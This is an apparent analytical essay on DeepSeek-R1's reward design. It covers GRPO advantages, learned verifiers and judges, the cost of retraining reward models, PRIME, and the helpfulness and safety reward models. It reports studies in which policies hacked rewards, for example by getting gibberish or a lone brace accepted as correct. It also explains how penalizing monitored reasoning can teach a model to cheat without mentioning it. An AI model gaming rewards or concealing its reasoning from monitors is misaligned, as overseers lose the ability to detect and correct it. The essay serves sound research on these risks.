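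A run of a few hundred steps would have given the policy little time to exploit a bad reward, but it would also have missed the improvements R1-Zero made late in training. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report a substantial jump in both accuracy and answer length at that point. The word "wait", which often marks a point where the model reconsiders its reasoning, was almost absent early in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

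The choice of settings complicates the argument. DeepSeek could use a weak penalty and a moving reference because it trusted its rules. With a learned reward, it could have kept the reference fixed and returned to DeepSeekMath's heavier penalty. So R1-Zero's settings show that a learned reward would have been a bad match for this recipe. It is less clear whether a more cautious recipe could have produced the same reasoning, but if a penalty only works like early stopping, that recipe would probably have reduced the exploration DeepSeek wanted.

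### Small biases at full strength

GRPO may make these problems worse. DeepSeek doesn't argue this, but it can be inferred from GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.04. The mean is 4.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0173, so in GRPO the last answer's advantage is 0.03 / 0.0173, or +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. A right-or-wrong reward gives the same advantages when one answer in four is right, so GRPO pushes the policy just as hard toward an answer that scored 0.04 higher as toward the only correct one.

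The same thing happens at any scale, because multiplying all the gaps between scores by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about their own reward model for software agents: GRPO compares the attempts at one task with each other, so adding the same amount to all their scores has no effect.

This matters less than it might seem, for two reasons. First, if the extra 0.04 is random, it will favor one kind of answer on this question and another kind on the next, and the effects will mostly cancel over many questions. Only a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer answers, will add up. Second, a small bias has little effect when the answers differ substantially in quality. If one of the answers scoring 4.00 had scored 1.00 instead, the answer with 4.04 would get an advantage of +0.60, only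 slightly more than the +0.57 for the remaining two.

So the bias dominates only when the answers are otherwise about equally good. But such groups become more common as training goes on, because the policy gets more of its training questions right every time. Once every answer in a group is right, a rule-based reward stops changing the policy, but a neural reward model goes on doing so. The further the policy has progressed, the larger the share of its training signal that comes from the reward model's quirks. (Groups of sixteen wrong answers are less clear-cut, since a good reward model might usefully favor the attempt that came closest.)

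Some results from other groups fit this account. *RLPR* (2025), which replaces the answer checker with a reward computed from probabilities, reports that training became more stable after the researchers removed samples whose rewards had a low standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward the most in those samples, though the filtering could also help for other reasons.

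Another approach is to use a coarser score. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) used a language model to judge whether a response satisfied each rule in a list, then added the share of rules satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score. They argue that yes-or-no judgments leave less room for mistakes than a continuous score. Over two training episodes, they saw less reward hacking than with the learned reward model alone. Their task was general helpfulness, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen in mathematics.

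### Tests on mathematics

DeepSeek's only published example of reward hacking involves its helpfulness model, so evidence about tasks with checkable answers has to come from elsewhere. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for an approach much like R1-Zero's, in which a function that checks answers replaces the reward model. It reports better results on targeted benchmarks such as GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), with no loss on other tasks. This shows that the approach works, but testing DeepSeek's reason fairly requires training the same policy on the same questions with different sources of reward.

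Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison for mathematics verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first checked how well existing rule-based verifiers judge finished answers. When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, usually because the answer was in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key had "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, whose answers were more varied.

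The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, changing only the verifier. In the hybrid setups, rules checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. At each checkpoint, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge answers to 1,000 training questions, so they could see whether the rewards still matched the answers' actual correctness.

| Verifier | Average on six benchmarks, best checkpoint | Reward hacking |
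|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | None detected |
| Rules plus an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | None detected |
| Rules plus the same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 55.6 | From about iteration 450 |

The untuned verifier beat the rules by 2.3 points, so using a neural network in the reward is not always harmful. The fine-tuned verifier better illustrates what DeepSeek feared. Fine-tuning raised its precision on a fixed set of answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 iterations, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier, which accepted a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish as a correct answer. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

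This result is strong evidence that a reward model's accuracy on familiar answers is a poor guide to its behavior under training. Gao and colleagues, however, had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data resist optimization about equally well. The two findings may be compatible, since fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but more vulnerable to strange ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, misleading opening phrases fooled it 35% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning.

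The policy never exploited the untuned verifier during training, even though the verifier accepted empty symbols as correct in 23.6% of direct attacks. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, a stronger policy or a longer run might have exploited it.

All these verifiers had access to the correct answer. The neural reward models that DeepSeek rejected did not, so they would probably be easier to exploit. The result also casts some doubt on the claim by Guo and colleagues that language models are robust judges when they have a reference answer. Size seems to help, since on average only 1.2% of the attacks succeeded against a general model with 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger, so DeepSeek may well have had good results with its own judge. But 12.0% of the attacks succeeded against a mathematics model of the same size as the general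 model.

One neural verifier, xVerify, withstood both kinds of test. It outputs a verdict without reasoning first, so an attacker has no chain of reasoning to steer. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004. Accuracy on AIME rose to 21.7% with no late collapse, compared with 15.3% for the run with rules alone. This is a counterexample to the idea that long training will always break a neural reward, although a defender of DeepSeek can reply that xVerify only compares an answer with the key, which is easier than judging a solution unaided.

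### Tests on other checkable tasks

Code can only partly check an instruction such as "write under 200 words and keep a friendly tone", because it can count words but can't judge tone. *VerIF* (2025) compares policies trained with code checks alone, with a language model's judgments alone, and with both. The reward rose fastest when a language model did all the checking, and the paper suggests that this verifier may have been easier to fit or hack. The combination produced the best policy. Code alone did much worse, but it couldn't check about 78% of the constraints in the training data.

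The comparison by Wan and colleagues is closer to what DeepSeek avoided, because their neural judges had no answer key. They trained two agents to operate a computer through its screen, on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that includes programs to check whether the agent succeeded. They compared those programs with three neural judges: CUAJudge, OS-Themis and their own SeekJudge. Each run lasted 75 steps with no KL penalty. For one agent, they scored every training attempt with both the judge and the checking program to see whether the two pass rates rose together.

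| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the program's pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Average success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 31.6% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points | 25.1% |

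CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the program's at first and 17.7 points higher by the end. Some of the rise that the program didn't confirm might be due to errors in the program. In a separate exercise, a person reviewed 71 attempts on which another AI judge and a rule disagreed, and sided with the judge on 48 of them. But if CUAJudge's extra passes had mostly been real successes that the program missed, its agent would probably have done better on the test tasks.

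A judge that resists exploitation can still provide a poor training signal. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but the agent trained with it did little better than the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was stricter than the program throughout and passed far fewer attempts.

SeekJudge is the result hardest to reconcile with DeepSeek's position. Training with it beat training with the checking program by 3.3 points on the test tasks, averaged over two agents and three kinds of task, even though the same program scored those tasks. Its reward also included an average of scores for individual steps, a mild version of the process rewards DeepSeek had abandoned. In one setting, adding the step scores raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%.

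But the runs were very short. With 8 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each, 75 steps produced about 4,800 attempts, roughly a thousandth of the number of answers R1-Zero produced. That was enough for CUAJudge to go badly wrong. SeekJudge did much better, but 4.2 points of its rise were already unconfirmed, and the runs were too short to show whether that gap would level off or keep growing.

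## The second reason: the cost of retraining a reward model

DeepSeek's second reason for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks is that retraining them is expensive. When a policy starts to exploit a reward model, the obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Guo and colleagues cover the expense in a single sentence, which also mentions the added complexity, and they give no figures.

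This reason depends on the first one, and the case against learned rewards needs both. A reward model needs retraining because the policy's answers drift away from those it was trained on. If the reward model stayed accurate for the whole run, DeepSeek would need to train it only once. If retraining were reliable and took little compute, reward hacking would matter much less, because a developer could repair each flaw soon after the policy began to exploit it.

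### The retraining loop

DeepSeek had tried the remedy in 2024. *DeepSeekMath* calls it iterative GRPO, and justifies it by saying that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. A complete loop has five steps:

1. Sample new answers from the current policy. Reinforcement learning produces these anyway: R1-Zero wrote 204,800 answers every 400 steps.
2. Label the answers. In DeepSeekMath, the labels came from a rule that checked final answers.
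3. Refit the reward model. DeepSeekMath continued training the old model instead of starting again, and mixed in 10% of historical data. The usual purpose of such a mixture is to keep a network from forgetting what it learned earlier. Without it, the policy might be able to go back to an old exploit.
4. Check the new reward model. DeepSeekMath's published algorithm has no such step. A test on held-out answers is cheap, but the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues did better on a test of that kind and then failed in training. Training a trial policy against the new model would be more convincing and much more expensive.
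5. Put the new model to work. DeepSeekMath also reset the reference model to the current policy at this point.

DeepSeek ran two rounds of this retraining on a policy with 7 billion parameters. Performance improved significantly on both benchmarks it tracked, especially in the first round. So the remedy worked, but DeepSeek tried it only at a small scale. Answers in that project were limited to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was 32 times higher for most of its run and 64 times higher at the end.

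Choosing how often to retrain is also hard. Retraining can only teach the reward model to reject exploits that already appear in the sampled answers. In the run by Huang and colleagues, hacking became visible at around iteration 450. If the reward model had been retrained every 400 iterations, the retraining at iteration 400 would have included few or no examples of the hacking, and the policy would have had hundreds of iterations to exploit the flaw before the next retraining at iteration 800. More frequent retraining would shorten that window but take more resources.

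Running this loop on mathematics is odd, because a rule that can label answers for the reward model could also reward the policy directly. DeepSeekMath argued for the reward model on the grounds that its graded scores let GRPO reinforce some answers more than others. In its experiments, GRPO with the reward model beat a simpler method that reinforced all correct answers equally. But the simpler method also didn't penalize wrong answers, whereas GRPO penalizes them even with a right-or-wrong reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the reward model was needed, and R1-Zero later did very well using GRPO with rule-based rewards.

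### Where the costs fall

Labels can be nearly free or extremely expensive, depending on what the reward model must learn. An outcome reward model for mathematics needs only the labels an answer checker produces, but a process reward model needs a label for every step of a solution. Even careful human labels are unreliable. DeepSeekMath cites an estimate that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a set of step labels by trained annotators, are wrong.

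The automatic alternative is to stop an answer partway, let the policy finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the correct result. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how many tokens this takes when the counts are used directly as rewards. They cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. The continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated in their runs.

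Scoring answers also takes GPU time and memory, even if the reward model is never retrained. According to the supplement by Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek's software loads the reward model onto the GPUs after the policy has finished writing, runs it over the new answers, and then moves it to system memory or disk to make room for the next phase. DeepSeek's helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1, so at one byte per parameter its weights would take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold.

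Rule-based checks don't need GPU memory, but they tend to be slow. DeepSeek runs them in parallel with the writing and scoring phases to hide the delay.

Scoring answers with a reward model would add less GPU time than this suggests, however. The GPUs already have to run the reference model over the answers to compute the KL penalty. R1-Zero also generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 training steps, so DeepSeek would have had to load a reward model only once every 16 steps.

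Retraining a reward model also changes the reward during training, and this drawback is the hardest to quantify. After a refit, the same answer may get a different score. A uniform shift in the scores doesn't affect GRPO, but it makes the reward curve harder to interpret. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after a refit, the policy may have improved, or the new reward model may just give higher scores. With R1-Zero's accuracy reward, the curve was the share of training questions the policy got right.

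### An estimate for R1-Zero

R1-Zero's training occupied 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek spent another 5,000 on creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 on training R1. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. (This leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model.)

DeepSeek hasn't published the cost of training a reward model, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The helpfulness model trained for one pass over 66,000 pairs of responses, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. If the limit applied to each response and every response reached it, the model read

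$$66{,}000 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \approx 1.08 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that pretraining took 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, one fit takes about 195 GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero with a reward model of this kind and fitted it once for each of the run's 26 stretches of 400 steps, the fits would have taken about 5,100 GPU-hours in total.

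| Estimated cost | Assumed length of each response | GPU-hours | Share of R1-Zero's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit | 8,192 tokens | 195 | 0.2% |
| 26 fits | 8,192 tokens | 5,100 | 5% |
| 26 fits | 32,768 tokens | 20,200 | 20% |
| Scoring all 5.3 million answers once | 8,192 tokens | 2,600 | 3% |

The last row uses a common rule of thumb that, for networks of this type, scoring a token takes a third as much compute as training on it.

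Fitting the reward model 26 times would have added about 5%, or $10,000, to the cost of the run. DeepSeek spent roughly that much on all of V3's post-training, so calling the cost "substantial" isn't absurd. But a 5% saving seems too small to make a company change its whole approach to rewards.

The third row allows for the longer inputs that a reward model for reasoning would have to process. Its estimate is probably too high, because most answers are much shorter than the limit. The mathematics examples in R1's fine-tuning data averaged about 6,100 tokens and the coding examples about 7,400, although R1-Zero's answers late in training may well have been longer.

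Other omissions could make the estimate too low. Long inputs take more compute per token than short ones, and a small fitting job may use the hardware less efficiently than a pretraining run that DeepSeek had spent months optimizing. The estimate also leaves out the time spent moving models in and out of memory, any trial runs to check a new reward model, and failed refits. It also assumes that 66,000 pairs are enough for each retraining, which nobody outside DeepSeek can check.

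The biggest omission is labels. With the settings of Singh and colleagues, step labels for the 132,000 responses in each refit would require 20 continuations per response, or about 69 million over 26 refits. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers in its entire run. Continuations are shorter than full answers, but generating them would still multiply the compute for the run several times over. Preference labels would also take a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3 judged each of the 66,000 helpfulness pairs four times, so repeating that for every refit would take nearly 7 million judgments.

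So the objection about computing power is strong against process reward models that need step labels, but weak against outcome reward models whose labels come from an answer key. Against those outcome models, DeepSeek has to rely mostly on its complaint about complexity and on the point that it could already use the answer key as a reward.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to DeepSeek in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They cite DeepSeek's conclusions on process reward models and agree about the problem, but think it can be solved. Their method, PRIME, gets step-level rewards without step labels and retrains the reward model continuously.

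PRIME's reward model is an ordinary language model, which starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for each token is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the probability the reward model assigns to token y_t given the question and the text so far, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant set to 0.05. If the reward model assigns a token twice the probability that the frozen copy does, the token's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.035; if it assigns half the probability, the reward is about −0.035. The two models start out identical, so every token's reward is initially zero.

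The rewards of all the tokens add up to a score for the whole answer. Training the reward model raises this score for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones, and the model learns the token rewards in the process. The only labels it needs are the answer checker's results, which the policy's training requires anyway. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this kind of reward model and reports that it beat a strong baseline trained on automatically generated step labels, using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels did not improve it further.

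At each training step, PRIME samples answers, checks them, updates the reward model on the results, and then updates the policy using both those results and the token rewards. Each step therefore includes the whole retraining loop except the check on the new reward model.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same training using only the answer checker, both on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the checker alone. It scored 5 points higher on MATH-500 but no higher on AIME, where both policies scored 20.0%. Each PRIME step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), and almost all of the extra time was spent updating the reward model. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time overall.

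They also compared an updated reward model with a frozen one. Both started from a model that they had trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples. The frozen model was good at telling right answers from wrong ones at first, and became steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated model became better. This is good evidence for DeepSeek's first reason and against its second: a fixed reward model did decay, and continuous retraining fixed the problem at a moderate price. (Surprisingly, the expensive advance training didn't help. The reward model that started as a plain copy of the policy did better than either.)

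If the 28% overhead carried over to R1-Zero, it would have added about 28,000 GPU-hours, or $57,000, and kept DeepSeek's cluster busy for a little over two more days. That is a small amount compared with the $5.6 million DeepSeek gives for training V3, and PRIME would have recovered it if it had also reduced the number of training steps. Nobody knows whether it would have, because PRIME's longest comparison lasted 800 steps and produced about 820,000 answers, less than a sixth of R1-Zero's total, from a policy about a hundredth of the size. At the end of that comparison, PRIME was still ahead by 3.7% and showed no sign of collapse.

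Long answers might also be a problem for PRIME, which credits each token with the sum of the rewards of all the tokens after it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in describing a rival method called PURE, explains that summing imperfect process rewards this way amplifies their errors, and that a policy can exploit steps whose rewards are mistakenly high. Many such errors could accumulate over an answer of 30,000 tokens.

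### Comparisons at equal cost

PRIME's results also depend on how the methods are compared. In 1,668 training runs on six small models, Singh and colleagues gave each method the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and GPU time. They found that rewards for intermediate steps can look good when both methods get the same number of updates but bad when they get the same amount of computing.

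Their clearest example is the reward based on sampled continuations. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. With the same number of generated tokens, it completed only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and scored 14.3 points lower. With the same training time, it scored 7.8 points lower. They also tried variants that needed less compute and longer runs, but none of the four variants they tested beat ordinary GRPO in the same training time.

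Those variants sample continuations, and PRIME was designed to avoid that extra computation. The same study also tested a method closer to PRIME, a small learned critic that predicts from the policy's internal state whether an unfinished answer will succeed. The researchers refitted the critic at every iteration on earlier answers, so it shares PRIME's main idea, which is to update continuously from outcome labels with little computation. With equal numbers of tokens, one version of the critic finished 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO and the other 0.4 points behind, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the critic added 23 to 24% to the training time, and once the researchers accounted for that, both versions were behind, by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

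This overhead is close to PRIME's 28%, and it is worthwhile only if the better reward signal saves enough steps to make up for it. PRIME apparently saved enough, but the critic did not. This may be because the critic was a simple linear predictor, while PRIME's reward model is a full language model. Tuning may also explain some of the difference. Singh and colleagues raised the accuracy of ordinary GRPO by 1.9 points on one model just by doubling the learning rate, so part of PRIME's 4.1-point lead could disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

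The study tests only a PRIME-style reward, not PRIME itself, as a control in an experiment on whether different rewards push the policy in a useful direction. This reward showed no alignment with the direction that would improve accuracy. But the researchers computed it from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate reward model trained on outcomes, so the result is weak evidence against the full method.

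Even if PRIME works at R1's scale, it still needs rules, because the answer checker supplies its labels and part of its reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with a binary outcome, such as right or wrong. That may be slightly too strict, since Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the outcome for code, but the method needs some outcome that a developer can trust. Essays have no such outcome, so each refit would need new judgments from people or from another model. The same is true of proofs in ordinary language, though DeepSeek later trained verifiers for those.

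## The preference reward models of the last 400 steps

At the end of R1's training, DeepSeek used two preference reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to score answers to requests such as essays, advice and role-play.

### The helpfulness model

DeepSeek used its own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge responses, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had paid contractors to rank GPT-3's outputs. For each comparison, V3 received a user's question, two candidate responses and instructions in the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others. The helpfulness reward model therefore learned V3's preferences, although Guo and colleagues describe the purpose of the reward models as capturing human preferences. Human judgments influenced it only indirectly, through V3's own training.

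Guo and colleagues print the instructions given to V3. It had to write its own answer first and use it to find mistakes in the two responses. It then had to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant, concise and, where the question called for it, creative, and what important information was missing. If a question was ambiguous, asking the user for clarification counted as more helpful than guessing. Finally, V3 had to give one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one response, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other.

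Language models used as judges can favor a response because of its position in the prompt. To counter this, DeepSeek asked V3 to judge each pair four times, randomized the order each time, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.

DeepSeek doesn't say how it turned verdicts into numbers. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would discard the pair. The threshold would also help with position bias. There is a one-in-eight chance that the same response comes first all four times. If V3 gave the first response an extra point each time, two equally good responses would differ by exactly 1, and DeepSeek would discard that pair too.

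DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. Otherwise the reward model might have learned to favor long answers, as some of the reward models Gao and colleagues describe did. The final set contained 66,000 pairs. None of the questions called for reasoning, and they came from public datasets or users who had agreed to share their data.

One drawback of this filtering is that the helpfulness model trained only on pairs with a clear winner. During reinforcement learning, it had to score sixteen answers by the same policy to the same question, and many of them would have been about equally good. GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores, so the model's scores counted fully even in close comparisons, which its training data had left out. Keeping the close pairs might not have helped much, though, because V3's labels for them would probably have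 been noisy.

The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1, plus a scoring head, a small component that turns the network's internal state into a single number. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the pairs in batches of 256, or about 258 updates. It describes the training loss only as pairwise. The usual loss of this kind is

$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

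where s is the score of a response. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores one point lower. Only the gap matters, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. This suits GRPO, which also uses only the differences between answers to the same question.

Guo and colleagues write the helpfulness reward as a function of two responses, A and B, but GRPO needs one number for each response. They never explain what the second response is during reinforcement learning. There probably isn't one, since the scoring head can score a single response. The formula may only describe how DeepSeek trained the reward model.

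But DeepSeek could also have compared each answer with a fixed reference response, or with the other fifteen answers to the same question, which would take 120 comparisons per question. The choice affects how the reward behaves as the policy improves. If the policy became clearly better than a fixed reference, its answers would win nearly every comparison, and the rewards would do little to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Anyone reproducing the stage has to guess which method DeepSeek used. DeepSeek also doesn't identify the models that wrote the candidate responses, or report how often the finished reward model agreed with people.

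### The safety model

For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses from language models, each labeled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The safety model learned to classify responses one at a time, without comparing them. This makes sense for safety, because two responses to a request for bomb-making instructions can both be unacceptable, and a ranking would still prefer one of them. (GRPO brings the ranking back to some extent. If all sixteen answers are unsafe, it still reinforces the ones that score highest.)

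DeepSeek doesn't say whether people or a model applied the labels, how many of the responses were unsafe, or what the labeling guidelines were. The guidelines may resemble the eleven safety standards it published for the filter on its own chat service. In the main paper, Guo and colleagues describe labeling individual responses as safe or unsafe, but in the supplement they write that both reward models learned from ranked responses.

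Long responses may have been a problem for the safety model. DeepSeek trained it with the same settings as the helpfulness model, including a limit of 8,192 tokens. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set no explicit limit on the length of the responses that the helpfulness model scored. If the same was true for the safety model, and DeepSeek kept the 32,768-token answer limit from R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the safety model may have had to score responses up to four times as long as any in its training data. The helpfulness model would rarely have received so much text, because it read only the final summary, while the safety model also read the reasoning.

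### The schedule and the combined reward

DeepSeek used only reasoning problems and rule-based rewards for the first 1,300 of the second reinforcement learning stage's 1,700 steps. It added the general prompts and the preference models for the last 400, or 23.5% of the stage, having found that more steps with preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues give the reward for a batch as

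$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning term is the rule-based reward used to train R1-Zero. The general term is a preference model's score plus a format reward, and the language term is the language consistency reward from the first reinforcement learning stage.

A single answer is probably never scored on both reasoning accuracy and preference, even though the sum includes terms for both. A request for a poem has no answer key, and a mathematics problem presumably gets no helpfulness score, so one of the first two terms should always be missing. Each general prompt also belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scores the answers. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it never weighs helpfulness against accuracy. The goals conflict only because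 training on every kind of prompt changes the same weights.

Scoring helpfulness and safety separately could have encouraged needless refusals, since an unhelpful refusal loses no reward on a safety prompt. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. R1 refused 5.6% of DeepSeek's in-house safety questions, compared with 8.1% for V3.

If the batch size stayed at 512, the last 400 steps produced 204,800 answers to 12,800 questions, and R1-Zero's run had produced 26 times as many. DeepSeek lists 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Even if every question in those steps had been general, R1 would have trained on at most about a sixth of these prompts. Reasoning problems were presumably still included, but DeepSeek doesn't disclose their share. If DeepSeek sampled prompts in proportion to the sizes of its datasets, the preference models scored about 96,000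 answers, including about 15,000 scored by the safety model.

DeepSeek kept most settings from the first reinforcement learning stage but lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, because higher temperatures led to incoherent text. A lower temperature makes the software pick the likeliest tokens more often. If the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the chance of picking the second to about 4%. The change may also have made the preference models safer to use, although DeepSeek doesn't give that as a reason, since the policy was less likely to produce a strange answer that a reward model overrated.

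The KL penalty probably did little to protect Dev3's abilities. If DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model every 400 steps, the last replacement came at step 1,600, after 300 steps with the preference models. From then on, the penalty would have measured drift from a policy already trained with those models.

### Which parts of a response the models read

R1 writes its reasoning first and then a summary for the user. The helpfulness model scored only the summary, because Guo and colleagues wanted it to assess how useful and relevant the response was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning.

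Interference was likely because V3's labeling instructions favor concise answers without mistakes, whereas R1's reasoning is long and often contains a wrong attempt that R1 later corrects. A helpfulness model that scored the reasoning might have rated it poorly, and training would then have discouraged the self-correction that R1 had learned from rule-based rewards.

The safety reward model scored the whole response, both reasoning and summary, to catch harmful content anywhere in it. Anyone who downloads and runs DeepSeek-R1 can read its reasoning, so dangerous instructions there are as usable as they would be in the summary, even if the summary refuses the request.

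DeepSeek's own tests show that this was a problem. HarmBench tests models on harmful requests, and higher scores mean safer behavior. Guo and colleagues report that R1, without any external filter, scored 58.0% with its reasoning hidden and 35.0% with it included. On five other safety benchmarks, hiding the reasoning changed the results by only about a point, and not always for the better. R1 did especially badly on HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the gap isn't only about dangerous information.

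The objection to scoring the reasoning is that a model may learn to hide what it is doing. Developers monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and penalizing those signs can remove them without changing the behavior. Suppose a model earns a reward for passing tests and sometimes cheats by writing code that works only on those tests. If it also receives a penalty whenever its reasoning mentions the cheating, it can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by cheating without mentioning it. Cheating silently still earns the reward, so training may favor it, and anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model was cheating less.

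In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the model's safety report, in which Google says it tries to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, because it wants to remain able to monitor reasoning. DeepSeek's safety model was in effect such a monitor, and DeepSeek used its output directly as a reward.

Training probably rewarded concealment less in R1 than in a model that cheats on tests. On R1's safety prompts, the safety model scored the summary and the reasoning together, so innocent-looking reasoning could not make up for a harmful answer, and no other reward model rewarded harmful answers. This training also used few answers, perhaps 15,000.

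A subtler risk is that R1 learned to stop writing down useful thoughts about danger. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are safe to mix, and R1's reasoning lists the combinations that produce toxic gas so that the summary can warn against them. If the safety model marks that list as unsafe, training makes such reasoning less likely, even though it leads to a safer answer. DeepSeek hasn't published any test for this.

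Scoring only the summary doesn't completely protect the reasoning either. GRPO gives the whole response one advantage, so when a summary scores well, the reasoning before it becomes more likely too. The same weights also produce both parts, so habits the policy learns for one may spread to the other. thezvi names indirect pressure as one possible reason written reasoning is getting harder to monitor.

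Researchers at Google don't seem to regard all training on written reasoning as equally risky. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists norms for written reasoning among the highlights of the Google DeepMind safety team's work, including a framework for when developers can safely optimize it. DeepSeek's choice seems defensible for such a short stage, because harmful text in the reasoning was a problem and R1 had little incentive to hide anything. It would be much harder to defend in a long training run, or in one that also rewarded the behavior the safety model penalized.

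### What changed between Dev3 and R1

Guo and colleagues report results for each checkpoint, so readers can compare R1's second reinforcement learning stage with its first, which used no preference models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | First stage: Dev1 to Dev2 | Second stage: Dev3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests, judged by a language model | 50.1 to 55.8 | 62.1 to 87.6 |
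| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests, judged by a language model | 77.0 to 73.2 | 75.6 to 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 71.7 to 72.0 | 78.1 to 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 to 74.0 | 78.1 to 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | Programming contests | 1,534 to 1,687 | 1,746 to 2,029 |

The two benchmarks that measure user preferences improved most, with gains of 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues call the gains in code and mathematics marginal. That is fair for AIME but not for Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

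The results in the last column can't all be credited to the preference models. DeepSeek used these models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, and it published no results from the point where it introduced them. The rise on Codeforces, for example, probably came from the rule-based rewards, since the helpfulness model's training data contained no reasoning questions.

The last 400 steps probably account for most of the gains on the two preference benchmarks, which were 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. In the first reinforcement learning stage, rule-based training raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points, and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Another 1,300 steps of the same kind of training would not have produced the later gains unless it worked very differently on Dev3.

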